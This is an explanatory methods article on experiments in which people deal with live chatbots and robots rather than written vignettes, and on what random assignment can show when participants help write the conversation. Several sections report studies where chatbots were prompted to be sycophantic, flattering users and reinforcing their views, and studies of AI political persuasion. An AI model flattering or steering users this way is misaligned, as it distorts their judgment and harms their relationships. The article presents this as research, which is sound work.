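# Experiments in which people interact with real language models or robots: naturalness, experimental control and transfer to everyday use

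## What these experiments are and why naturalness and control conflict

Experiments with live language models and robots study how people behave with a working system. Participants talk to it, bargain with it, take its advice or work beside it, and the researcher measures what they think or do afterwards. Many other studies of the same questions only describe a machine and ask people how they would react to it. Unlike a fixed description, a working system answers each person differently, which brings the encounter closer to ordinary use but makes it harder to say exactly what the experiment tested.

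Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran such an experiment in an online survey. A participant reads that she has $3 and may send any part of it to a stranger. Whatever she sends is doubled, but has a one-in-ten chance of being lost. She clicks a button to show that she leans towards sending a substantial amount. A chat window then opens with an editable first message already written for her, and she discusses the decision with a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes before deciding how much to send.

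She cannot see that the chatbot is following one of two sets of instructions, chosen in effect by a coin toss. One set is designed to make it respond like consumer products such as ChatGPT. The other is the same except for an added instruction to strengthen people's confidence in the option they lean toward and in their own arguments for it. This makes the chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more ready to flatter and agree with people. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions drawn from a set of thirty, with no chat for three or four of the ten.

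### What a live conversation adds and what it takes away

The two economists could have used a vignette, a written description of a flattering chatbot that participants imagine or judge. This would have been cheaper, and everyone in a condition would have read the same words. But the text of a leaflet or vignette is fixed, whereas a conversation partner can ask a participant why she disagrees or change tone when she turns hostile. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, give this as the reason why political scientists increasingly use conversations as treatments. Researchers who study the effects of messages have long shown all participants the same news story or advertisement. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Recalibrating the Compass*, see real-time dialogue as a way to study questions about persuasion and resistance that cannot be studied with a fixed text.

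Experiments with working systems can also surprise the people who study them. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict their result, and 82 percent expected AI advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart. In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot drew such people closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it was measurably sycophantic. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not reverse it. Expert predictions differ from answers to a vignette, but they suggest that plausible expectations about a conversation's effects can be very wrong.

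Letting participants converse naturally with a chatbot means that no two of them receive the same treatment. Fresh and Shin imagine a study of incivility in which a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are randomly assigned to the same rude chatbot. Both conversations start the same way, but the therapist calms the chatbot down within a few messages, while the troll insults it and the exchange escalates. Although both people were in the same condition, the therapist had a fairly civil conversation because of the kind of person she is. The difference in their experiences is therefore confounded with other differences between therapists and trolls, probably including the political attitudes that the study set out to measure.

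*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to have tested the same question with both vignettes and live chats. In two vignette experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply from an AI, either flattering or not. In a live experiment, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Flattery made people feel more "in the right" in all three experiments, by 2.07 and 1.55 points on a seven-point scale in the vignettes and by 1.03 points in the live chat. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, the team called the live study "less controlled but more ecologically valid", because each person brought a different conflict and the conversations varied.

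The effect was roughly half as large in the live chat as in the vignettes, but naturalness may not be the reason, because the experiments differ in much more than the medium. The vignettes used quarrels in which an online crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong, and participants gave their ratings from the viewpoint of an imagined user. In the live chat, participants rated their own conduct in a real relationship, about which they presumably had settled views. Any of these differences could have shrunk the effect. It still went in the same direction in the live chat, where there was less experimental control.

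### The vocabulary of validity

Random assignment means that chance alone decides which participants enter which condition. With enough participants, the groups resemble each other on average in both measured and unmeasured traits, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from the condition. Internal validity is the degree to which a researcher can attribute such a difference to the intended cause. Participants in a live chat can still be randomly assigned, but the intended cause is harder to isolate, because a hidden instruction to be supportive may also make a chatbot wordier or less informative.

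For this reason, researchers run a manipulation check, which measures whether the counterpart (the system or person the participant deals with) behaved, or came across, as its condition required. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might bear on the thirty decisions. They had a second language model mark which of these the chatbot raised in each of about 10,000 conversations, and compared a random subset of its ratings with those of human assistants. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it favoured the participant's leaning, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. The instruction worked, but it also made the chatbot more agreeable and more flattering in tone, and the experiment cannot fully separate these changes.

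The same data suggest that participants may have influenced the treatment they received. When the chatbots answered only the standard opening messages, the two conditions scored 23 and 66 points, a difference of about 43. Over whole conversations, the difference was 30. What participants wrote may have made the two chatbots more alike, but a longer exchange also gives any chatbot more room to mention both sides, so the smaller difference doesn't establish that participants caused it.

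External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, systems, tasks and settings. Naturalness, which psychologists also call ecological validity, is a narrower concept. It is how closely the interaction resembles one people would have outside the study. People often confuse the two. A study of natural chats with one company's model, using participants who are younger and better educated than the public, may tell us little about other models or other people. An unnatural task can still support wide conclusions if it isolates a cause that operates in many places.

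### A few facts about language models

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next and draws one at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Two participants who type exactly the same message can therefore get different replies. The replies may differ only in phrasing, or they may lead the conversations in different directions.

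A setting called temperature governs how much chance enters. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Suppose one token scores a single point higher than another. At a temperature of 1 the model picks it 2.7 times as often as its rival. At 0.5 the ratio rises to 7.4, and at 2 it falls to 1.6. A low temperature thus makes replies more alike across participants, but it does nothing about the larger source of variation, which is that participants write different things.

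The hidden instructions in the sycophancy experiment are a system prompt (or system message), a set of standing instructions, normally invisible to the user, that shape all of a model's replies without scripting them. Fresh and Shin count the prompt, the temperature and the model's training as parts of a conversational policy, the whole set of rules that governs how the counterpart replies to any given history of messages. The researcher controls only this policy, and the conversation depends on the participant as well.

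Most people use these models on a company's website or in its app, where researchers can neither see nor change the system prompt. Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025), in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, note that some studies send participants to such a public site and then back to the survey, which is easy but gives up most of the control. Researchers can instead use the provider's programming interface (API). Their software sends the system prompt and the conversation so far to the provider's computers, receives the next reply and shows it in a chat window within the survey. This lets researchers write the instructions and keep the transcript. But the provider still runs the model and can update or withdraw it, and its service sometimes fails. In 20 of Conlon and Schwardmann's chats, the participant saw only their own opening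 message because no reply came.

### Confederates, two kinds of realism, and virtual people

Psychologists had the same difficulty long before chatbots. To study how people respond to a rude stranger, or to a group that is plainly wrong, they used confederates, who play a role set by the researcher and have traditionally been trained actors. A confederate who has to be rude to forty people in a week gets tired of it or better at it, and likes some of them more than others. Confederates also usually know which condition they are acting out, and may guess what result the researcher hopes for.

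The obvious remedy was a tight script. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s the confederates called out agreed wrong answers about the lengths of lines, and did little else. Every participant faced nearly the same group, but none of them could have a conversation with it. (Robot researchers found a different way round with the Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden person operates a machine that seems to act by itself.)

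Asch's experiments also show that "realism" can mean two different things. Hardly anyone judges the lengths of lines in company, yet the situation gripped the participants. In the 1960s, the social psychologists Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith distinguished mundane realism from experimental realism. The encyclopedia entry *Realism, Experimental* defines mundane realism as the similarity of the research situation to everyday life, and experimental realism as the degree to which an artificial situation feels like a real experience. A later methods textbook by Aronson, Ellsworth and colleagues kept the distinction, and discussed under a separate heading how an experiment's impact on participants relates to control over the experiment. The $3 decision has little mundane realism, since gifts between strangers do not double in everyday life, but the money and the advice are real.

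In 2002, Jim Blascovich and colleagues argued in *Immersive Virtual Environment Technology as a Methodological Tool for Social Psychology* that headsets and motion tracking could ease the trade-off between control and mundane realism. A virtual person can stand in a lifelike room and still do the same thing for every participant. The researchers also expected virtual environments to help with two other long-standing complaints, because laboratories could copy each other's materials exactly and reach people beyond the usual student samples.

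Groom, Sherman and Conrey (2002), in *What Immersive Virtual Environment Technology Can Offer to Social Cognition*, replied in the same journal that the trade-off might be "an issue of psychology rather than procedure and design". Virtual reality feels real partly because participants can look and walk where they like, but this also lets them decide what they see. Researchers must still choose between restricting participants' freedom and accepting that their experiences will differ. Participants wearing tracking equipment also know that someone is studying them. Groom and colleagues also doubted the promise of exact copying, because what varies most between laboratories is the experimenter's enthusiasm and the improvised parts of the instructions, which can't be shared in a file.

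They were still enthusiastic about the technology, for nearly the opposite reason. Because a virtual world is artificial, researchers can use it to separate things that always occur together in life. A white participant could take on a Black virtual identity and sit a test described as measuring intelligence. If the participant then did worse, growing up with that identity could not be a necessary part of the cause. On this view, artificiality improves internal validity. It also helps with external validity, because someone who knows why an effect occurs can work out where else to expect it.

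Hundreds of virtual reality studies followed, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Virtual Reality* entry still describes the method as offering "the best of both worlds". Its popularity does not show that Groom and colleagues were wrong. The virtual people of 2002 also could not hold an open-ended conversation. Language models can, and Bermudez Schettino and colleagues observe that researchers can now give them roles and personas that once required trained actors. But language models share a drawback with human confederates, which is that nobody fixes their exact words beforehand. Unlike a confederate, a model does not get tired, though it may recognise from its instructions that it is taking part in research. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether such awareness explained their results and found that it did not.

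Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues (2026) renew the hope of 2002 in *HARP*, which presents a research platform with configurable live chatbots as a way to improve control while keeping the responsiveness of a real system. They had not yet collected data with it. The objection about freedom applies more strongly here than it did to headsets, because a person in a chat can type anything.

Researchers usually place naturalness and control at opposite ends of a single line. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, places experiments on a spectrum of control that runs from the laboratory to the field. On this view, every step towards ordinary life reduces control. Several decisions in the studies above don't fit this view well. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues made their chat window look like a familiar chatbot, which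 made the encounter more natural without changing the difference between conditions. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models and found their ordinary chatbot about as sycophantic as the average one, so they learned something about external validity without changing what participants experienced. Letting people write whatever they like for four minutes does reduce control, as the examples of the therapist and the troll show. Researchers still need to test, design by design, whether there is one fixed trade-off between naturalness and control or several separate choices, some of which make an experiment more natural without reducing control.

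## Choosing between a description, a script, a hidden human and a live system

A researcher studying how people respond to an AI system can choose between six kinds of counterpart. These range from a description or film of a system, which is the least natural, to a commercial product that participants use as its customers do. The table lists the six in only rough order of naturalness, because a good human operator may hold a more natural conversation than a language model with a restrictive system prompt.

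| Counterpart | What stays fixed | What varies | What researchers can record | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette, written or filmed | Everything participants read or watch | How they picture the situation | Ratings, stated intentions, reading time | Judgments and expectations; situations too harmful or complicated to stage |
| Recorded or scripted reply | The words of the reply | How well the reply fits the person | The same, plus real choices and written answers | The effect of one message, or of a different label on the same message |
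| Rule-based program | The response to every possible move | Which moves participants make | Every move, its timing, earnings | How people respond to a known strategy |
| Hidden human operator | The role and guidelines | The operator's wording, speed, mood and guesses | Transcript, audio, video, the operator's choices | Machines that do not exist yet or do not work reliably |
| Live model set up by the researcher | Model, system prompt, settings | Every conversation | Full transcript with timings | Effects that depend on give and take |
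| Unmodified commercial product | The task, and perhaps the product's name | Version, hidden instructions, memory of the user, how people use it | Results of the task; chats only if participants share them or record their screens | What access to the product does |

### Descriptions and scripts

*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), a vignette study, lists the usual reasons for using vignettes. Researchers can easily vary and combine factors, cover situations that would be complicated or unethical to stage, and give more context than an ordinary survey question does. *The New Social Image* (2026) used films to show viewers one such situation, an office meeting that included an AI assistant. The assistant was either competent or incompetent, and either took the initiative or waited to be asked. Staging all four combinations live would require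 an assistant that fails when required and colleagues who behave the same way every time.

A vignette can even contain a whole conversation, including the participant's side of it. Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* to study small talk by shopping chatbots. In their first experiment, 386 people imagined asking about a late order and read a transcript of the chat. The chatbot dealt with the order at once in one version and first talked about the flu for six turns in the other. Readers of the small-talk version were less satisfied, at 4.91 against 5.79 on a seven-point scale.

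But in this script the customer plays along, chatting about her commute and her plans to get a flu shot. A real customer could skip the small talk and type her order number, and the experiment cannot show how many would. The version with small talk is also much longer, so readers may have been reacting to the delay. In a third experiment, participants could give the chatbot some of ten points that they believed were worth money. Small talk lowered the average gift from 6.03 to 5.40 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. The effects on satisfaction in the first two experiments were larger, at 0.62 and 0.47 standard deviations. The stakes may not be the reason for this difference, because the third experiment also measured gifts instead of satisfaction. Dharmaputri and colleagues warn that imagined scenarios and standard scripts may limit external validity.

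Fixed text lets researchers put different labels on exactly the same words, which they can't do with live conversation. In the second of their vignette experiments on flattery, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants rated the supposed human 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale of moral trust. Yet the label made no significant difference to how far flattery changed their judgment of the quarrel in the vignette. If the team had used a real person and a real model, the replies would have differed in wording as well as in source.

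*RealityTest* (2026), which investigates how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, uses a method between a written description and a live conversation. Participants read a description of a situation and the last message of a conversation, then write whatever response they like. Each participant does this for four situations. The responses are easy to compare because everyone given the same situation answers the same message. However, participants get no reply, so the method captures only their first response.

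### Hidden humans, live models and commercial products

A hidden human operator lets researchers study a machine before anyone can build it, and this method is still common in robot studies. The operator can follow guidelines about when to help or what to refuse, but has the same weaknesses as other human confederates.

In text conversations, a language model can now often replace the operator. Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, recommend AI agents as "highly controlled" confederates whose name, persona and apparent nature researchers can vary while participants talk to them fairly freely. Researchers have less control over what the agent says than over its name and persona, because its replies depend on what each participant writes.

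Many live studies keep some control by fixing what the conversation is about. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used written moral scenarios, which 42 people in a pilot study rated for how immoral they were. Scenarios rated near the middle were the most useful because opinions could move in either direction. Participants discussed scenarios with a live chatbot in five-minute conversations. They spoke aloud and the chatbot replied in text, so that its tone of voice could not influence them. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026) also uses vignette-like scenarios, in a live dialogue about bias.

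Researchers who use an unmodified product give up most of the remaining control, and its responses may also depend on a participant's earlier chats. This matters less when the question is what happens when an employer gives staff access to a particular assistant, because the employer doesn't control those things either. Such a study can measure the effect of access without showing which feature of the assistant produced it.

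### Computer players in economic games

Economists have used artificial counterparts, mostly very simple ones, for more than fifty years. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019) reviews 90 experiments in which people played against or alongside computer players, programs that take the role of a participant in an economic game. These games allow only a few moves, such as naming a price, dividing a sum of money or accepting an offer, so the researcher can decide in advance how the program will respond to anything a participant does.

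When two people play each other and one plays badly by the standards of theory, she may have failed to work out the best strategy, or she may have correctly expected her opponent to play badly and adjusted to it. If the opponent is instead a program with a known strategy, the researcher can calculate the best reply and measure how far she falls short of it. Of the 46 experiments in the review that used a program following a theoretically optimal strategy, 37 explained that strategy fully to participants, which rules out their guesses about the opponent as an explanation for poor play.

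Public goods games show how much researchers can learn in this way. Suppose four people each have $10, and every dollar paid into a common fund returns 40 cents to each of the four. Each dollar paid in leaves the group as a whole 60 cents better off and the person who paid it 60 cents worse off. A selfish player who understands the rules pays nothing, yet people in laboratories regularly contribute. They may be generous, hope that others will return the favour, or misunderstand the rules.

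In 2002, Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban began a line of studies that separates these explanations by replacing the other players with programs whose contributions are fixed in advance. Generosity cannot influence such a program, and money does not benefit it, so anything people still contribute should come from confusion. March reports that contributions fall by around 50 percent, which suggests that confusion accounts for about half of what people ordinarily give. However, the experimenter keeps whatever the program earns, so some participants may be giving to the experimenter rather than contributing out of confusion.

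Replacing people with a program can also remove behaviour that affects the result. In some laboratory markets, sellers post prices and buyers then decide whether to buy. Economists often replaced the buyers with programs that accept any price below what the good is worth to the buyer, as theory assumes buyers do. Human buyers sometimes refuse high prices even when they would gain by buying, and this is their main way of discouraging sellers from charging more. Programmed buyers give the experimenter more control, but they can lead to quite different prices, and the results apply only to markets where buyers don't refuse in this way.

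People also behave differently merely because they are facing a machine. Across the 90 studies, March finds that people generally act more selfishly and more rationally with computer players, and often learn to exploit them. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less with them when they could gain by it, and felt no guilt about exploiting them. In one asset market in the review, price bubbles shrank when traders thought computers might be taking part, although none were. An experimenter who replaces a person with a program to remove uncertainty about the opponent therefore also changes how participants feel about the opponent. Only 54 of the 90 studies included a comparison without computer players.

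Nobody can write down a language model's strategy, so a researcher cannot calculate the best reply to it. Users of commercial AI cannot do so either, which is why March doubts that results from fully explained programs will carry over to most everyday dealings with AI. In a bargaining game with three possible offers, a rule-based program is still better for studying how well people respond to a given strategy, but a live model becomes useful when the players can talk.

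### Flattery in imagined and real disputes

The sycophancy experiments described earlier are the fullest test so far of whether a vignette and a live chat produce the same results. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, had one vignette experiment with 804 participants and one live experiment with 800. The version published in 2026 added the vignette experiment with human and AI labels, which had another 801 participants.

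In both formats, the AI either approved or disapproved of the person's behaviour. In the original vignettes, its style was also either warm or machine-like. For the live chat, people recalled a conflict of their own that resembled one of four examples, and Cheng and colleagues steered them towards conflicts that were ambiguous and fairly minor. All participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, and they also rated the AI.

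| Effect of flattery, in points on a seven-point scale | Vignettes (first experiment) | Live chat | Live effect as a share of vignette effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 | 50% |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 | 37% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 | 72% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 | 91% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 | 73% |

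Every effect in the table has the same direction in both formats, but the sizes differ, mainly for how people judged their own conduct. The 95% confidence intervals of the two experiments do not overlap for feeling in the right or for making amends. They overlap widely for the three ratings of the AI, so those effects may be equally large in both formats. An imagined quarrel therefore seems to have been a better stand-in when people judged the AI than when they judged themselves.

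The AI's response made less difference in the live chat, where people discussed their own quarrels, than in the vignettes. Rough averages worked out from the published percentages show which groups differed. Flattered participants felt about equally in the right in both formats, at 5.3 points in the vignettes and 5.2 in the chat. Those whose AI disapproved averaged about 3.3 in the vignettes and 4.2 in the chat, presumably because it is easier to admit fault on behalf of an imaginary person. Willingness to make amends was similar in both formats, at around 5, when the AI disapproved, but flattered participants were more willing to make amends in their own quarrels than in imagined ones. Perhaps they cared about the actual friend or relative, whatever the chatbot told them.

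Neither format had a neutral condition, because pilot participants often took neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore measure the difference between an approving AI and a disapproving one, but not how much each moved people from where they started.

### Prediction and persuasion

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested the effect of interaction more directly, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. A participant sees two boxes. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that she will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The money is in place before she chooses, so taking both boxes always earns a dollar more than taking Box B alone. Someone who believes that the AI can foresee her choice may still take only Box B, reasoning that people who do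 so tend to find $3 in it.

In their second study, 601 people faced either a supposed AI predictor or a random device. Half of each group first interacted with it, either by exchanging short messages with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 or by watching a random draw of similar length. The others only read that an "AI system" or a "random generator" would determine the contents. No AI made predictions in any condition. With the random device, 15.3 percent took only Box B, whether or not they had interacted with it. With the AI, 45.0 percent took only Box B after reading about it and 42.0 percent after chatting with it.

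The effect of the AI was 29.7 percentage points without the chat and 26.7 with it, which is not a significant difference. If the four groups were of equal size, the margin of error on that difference is about plus or minus 14 points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of chatting. The result is still plausible, because the treatment was a belief about what the AI could do, and the chat added little to that belief. People who had chatted with the AI guessed that its predictions were right 62.9 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for those who had only read about it.

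In a third study, Naito and Shirado gave 303 people vignettes with a similar structure, about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and an application for freelance work. People chose the equivalent of taking only Box B 10.6 percent of the time without a prediction and 26.7 percent of the time with an AI prediction. This 16-point effect is close to the 15 points in their first study and well below the effects in their second. Both earlier studies used real money, so the effect differed more between two paid versions of the same task than between the vignettes and the first paid version.

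Fixed text does less well in persuasion, because a speaker can answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared fixed text with conversation as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Some participants read a 200-word message that a model had written to change their mind on a political issue, and others discussed the issue with the model. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5. Conversation shifted opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with around 7 for the message.

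Part of the conversations' advantage may come from the amount of material rather than the interaction. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, whereas most people can read 200 words in about one minute, and a longer text can hold more arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they used strategies that included more factual claims. A third group that read the transcript of someone else's conversation would have helped to separate the effect of the amount of material from the effect of its fit to the person.

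In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) found no such advantage. They assigned 200 Hebrew speakers either to chat with a partner on Telegram or to read short paragraphs the partner had written. The partner was either a human or GPT-4. Participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions before and after. They changed 19.2 percent of their answers after chatting with the model and 18.4 percent after reading its paragraphs. The figures for human partners were 23.6 and 21.2 percent.

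With 50 people in each group, however, the margin of error on the difference between chatting with the model and reading its text is at least 7 percentage points. Yes-or-no answers also don't show shifts in opinion that stop short of changing sides. The bot's opinions were assigned at random, so on some questions it already agreed with the participant and had nothing to change. Because every group was exposed to persuasion, it is also unclear how many answers would have changed between the two questionnaires anyway. The much larger British experiments are therefore better evidence on whether conversation persuades more than reading.

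*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared eight results from single messages with four from interactive exchanges and found no significant difference, though the estimate slightly favoured interaction. The studies also differed in topic and model, and twelve results are too few to average out those differences.

### Do vignettes mislead?

The evidence comes from four papers that ran both formats, and only two of them asked participants to imagine anything. The messages in the persuasion experiments were real attempts to change participants' own opinions. None of the four papers reports an effect that reversed in the live format. Compared with the effect in the other format, the live effect was about half the size or less for judgments of one's own conduct in the quarrels, about the same in the box game, and roughly one and a half times as large in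 the British persuasion experiments.

Researchers can't correct vignette results by a standard factor, because switching to a live system changes several things at once, and those changes can have opposite effects. Having a stake in the quarrel may have made people harder to persuade, while in the persuasion experiments the live model had more time and a chance to respond.

A more serious risk is asking the wrong question. Participants in the labelling experiment trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A vignette that asked people whether they would listen to an AI might therefore have given the wrong answer, while one that measured their judgment after they had read the reply gave a result that held up in live chat. A vignette also cannot show how often something happens. Researchers can use the flu script to learn how readers judge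 a customer who chats along, but they need a working chatbot to learn whether customers chat along at all.

### Starting from the research question

A sensible choice is the most controlled counterpart with which the cause under study can still operate. A description or a labelled text is often enough when the cause is a belief about the counterpart, such as that it can predict people or that it is human. A scripted reply is enough when the cause is the content of a single message. When the cause is a strategy in a game with few moves, a rule-based program lets the researcher calculate what participants should have done. A hidden human operator makes sense when the cause is an ability that no available machine has.

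Participants need a live model if the effect being studied depends on the counterpart's replies, as in persuasion, negotiation or an escalating quarrel. Researchers can still fix the topic or the opening message with little loss. An unmodified product is the right choice when the study tests the effect of the product itself, as when a school wants to know whether to buy it.

The rule concerns whether an effect exists and its direction. Effect sizes differed between formats, so a researcher who wants to know how large an effect is in ordinary life should have participants talk to a working system about something that matters to them, even if a vignette has already settled the direction. Where this would be dangerous or unethical, researchers can still use the vignette but should not present its effect size as an estimate for real encounters.

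Researchers could also test what the live format itself contributes. The flattery experiments changed both the format and whether the quarrel was the participant's own, so their results cannot separate the two effects. A team could ask everyone to describe a conflict of their own, have a model write one reply to each person, and let a randomly chosen half continue the conversation. Any difference between the halves would come from the further exchange.

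## What random assignment can show when the participant helps write the conversation

In an experiment with a live model, researchers randomly assign the model's instructions, but the participant and the model then write the conversation together. Researchers often describe their results as the effect of "a civil conversation" or "an empathetic chatbot", as if they had given each participant a finished transcript. Fresh and Shin explain which of these claims random assignment supports and what else is needed to support the others.

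### From assignment to outcome

In their notation, *Z* is the condition that chance gives a participant, such as a civil or an uncivil chatbot. The condition fixes the chatbot's conversational policy, *π*. If the chatbot speaks first, *A*₀ is its opening message, *R*₁ the participant's reply and *A*₁ the chatbot's next message. The history before the chatbot's message at turn *t* is

*H*ₜ = (*A*₀, *R*₁, *A*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*ₜ),

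and the chatbot draws *A*ₜ according to the probabilities that *π* gives to each possible message after *H*ₜ.

The complete transcript is the realized conversation, *C*. A researcher scores it for a feature, *D*, such as incivility. It also has unmeasured features, *B*, such as how expert the chatbot seemed, which may also affect the outcome, *Y*. The participant's temperament, opinions and habits, *U*, shape the conversation through what she writes and also affect the outcome directly, as with the therapist and the troll.

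An estimand is the exact causal quantity a study is designed to measure. Fresh and Shin define a separate estimand for each part of this process, and the table gives the main ones. Each is an average over participants.

| Effect | Question it answers | When an experiment can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment: *Y*(*z*) − *Y*(*z*′) | What does placing someone in one condition instead of another do, whatever then happens in the chat? | When chance decides the condition |
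| Opening message: *Y*(*a*₀) − *Y*(*a*₀′) | What difference does the first message make? | When chance decides that message |
| Policy: *Y*(*π*) − *Y*(*π*′) | What happens if a company deploys one chatbot instead of another? | When chance decides the policy, and the policy stays the same for everyone who gets it |
| Message: *Y*(*H*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *Y*(*H*ₜ, *a*ₜ′) | What if the chatbot had written something else at this point? | Only if its messages vary by chance after the same history |
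| Feature: *Y*(*d*) − *Y*(*d*′) | What does incivility itself do? | Only if incivility varies independently of the participant and of every other feature that matters |
| Dosage: *Y*(*e*) − *Y*(*e*′) | What does a larger total amount of incivility do? | Only under the same conditions as for a feature |

Estimating the effects of assignment, opening message and policy requires little beyond the usual conditions for an experiment, chiefly that one participant's assignment does not affect another's outcome. The chatbot's policy must also stay the same throughout the experiment. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can violate this condition. It might learn from early participants which arguments work on people who distrust elections, and then treat later participants differently. The chatbot must also send its opening message before the participant writes anything, because otherwise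 that message is a reply to her.

Companies and public agencies often want to know a policy's effect, but that effect averages over very different conversations. A civil chatbot may also seem more knowledgeable and encourage people to write more, so higher trust afterwards doesn't show that civility was the cause. Measuring dosage, such as the number of uncivil turns, allows for the possibility that one rude sentence does nothing while ten do harm, or that empathy builds trust only until it starts to seem forced. But it doesn't isolate the effect of civility, because combative people collect more uncivil turns and the count therefore partly measures the person.

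### The therapist and the troll in numbers

Fresh and Shin give no figures for their example, so the ones here are invented to illustrate how large the errors can be. Suppose that half the participants are calm, like the therapist, and would rate their trust in democratic institutions at 60 out of 100 after a perfectly civil conversation. The other half are combative, like the troll, and would rate it at 40. Each point of incivility in the conversation lowers every participant's trust by 1 point.

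| Participants | Incivility with civil chatbot | Trust afterwards | Incivility with uncivil chatbot | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 59 | 2 | 58 |
| Combative | 3 | 37 | 8 | 32 |
| Average | 2 | 48 | 5 | 45 |

The assignment effect is 45 − 48 = −3. This is a correct measure of the uncivil chatbot's effect on these people compared with the civil one. The effect would be −1 if everyone were calm and −5 if everyone were combative, so another team could get a very different result with the same two chatbots by recruiting different people.

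A researcher who wants the effect of incivility itself might look only at the uncivil condition, where incivility varies a great deal. Participants there with 8 points of incivility score 26 points lower on trust than those with 2. That is a difference of −26/6, or about −4.3 per point, more than four times the true effect. The same comparison within the civil condition gives −22/2, or −11 per point. Both estimates overstate the effect because most of the gap in trust existed before the conversations began. Recruiting more participants would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

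Dropping people who fail a manipulation check can cause a similar error. The researcher might decide that a conversation with an incivility score of 2 was not really uncivil and exclude the calm participants from the uncivil condition. She would then compare an average trust of 32 with one of 48 and report an effect of −16. Random assignment made the two groups alike, but the exclusion removed calm people from only one of them.

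Random assignment offers a better way to estimate how much each point of incivility changes trust. The uncivil chatbot raised average incivility by 3 points, from 2 to 5, and lowered average trust by 3. Dividing the change in trust by the change in incivility gives −3/3 = −1, which is correct. This is called an instrumental-variable estimate because the researcher uses assignment as an instrument for changing incivility.

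The estimate is right only because the example assumes that the prompt affects trust through incivility alone. This assumption is called the exclusion restriction. Suppose the uncivil prompt also makes the chatbot seem less knowledgeable, which lowers everyone's trust by one more point. The difference between conditions becomes −4 and the estimate −1.3 per point. Researchers could not detect the error from the trust and incivility scores. Fresh and Shin consider the exclusion restriction especially hard to defend for conversations, because a prompt can change length, tone and engagement at once.

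The method also gives more weight to people whose conversations the prompt changes most. Suppose each point of incivility lowers trust by 2 points in calm people and 1 point in combative people, for an average effect of −1.5. If the prompt raises incivility by 1 point for calm people and 5 for combative people, the estimate is −3.5/3, or about −1.2. The error is larger if the prompt moves people in opposite directions. If calm people respond to rudeness so carefully that their incivility score falls from 1 to 0, while combative people still go from 3 to 8, the estimate is −1.5/2 = −0.75, weaker than the effect on either group. Fresh and Shin therefore also require that assignment never raise the feature for some people and lower it for others.

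A questionnaire about combativeness before the chat would help. In the original example, comparing the two conditions separately among calm people and among combative people gives −1 per point in both groups. But real participants differ in many ways that no questionnaire covers.

### Comparing single messages

Suppose a chatbot insults some participants at the fifth turn but not others, and a researcher then compares the two groups' trust. Fresh and Shin name three conditions for attributing the difference in trust to the insult. First, among people with the same history up to that turn, no trait may influence both the chatbot's next message and their later trust. Second, the message must mean the same thing to everyone who receives it after that history. Third, the chatbot must sometimes insult people with that history and sometimes not.

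They doubt that the condition about traits holds, since a transcript may fail to capture a participant's changing beliefs or engagement. For a language model, though, the condition is more plausible than they suggest, and it follows from their own definition of a policy. A model that receives only the system prompt and the transcript has no other information about the participant. If two participants with different traits were in the same experimental condition and had produced word-for-word identical histories, the model would be equally likely to give each possible reply to either of them. A human conversation partner in the same room might also react to a sigh or a raised eyebrow.

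In practice, hardly any two people produce identical conversation histories once they can type freely, so researchers have to compare histories that are merely similar, such as those with the same civility score. But the model responded to the full text, including remarks that the score ignores and that may reveal a good deal about the person who made them, so the comparison is confounded again.

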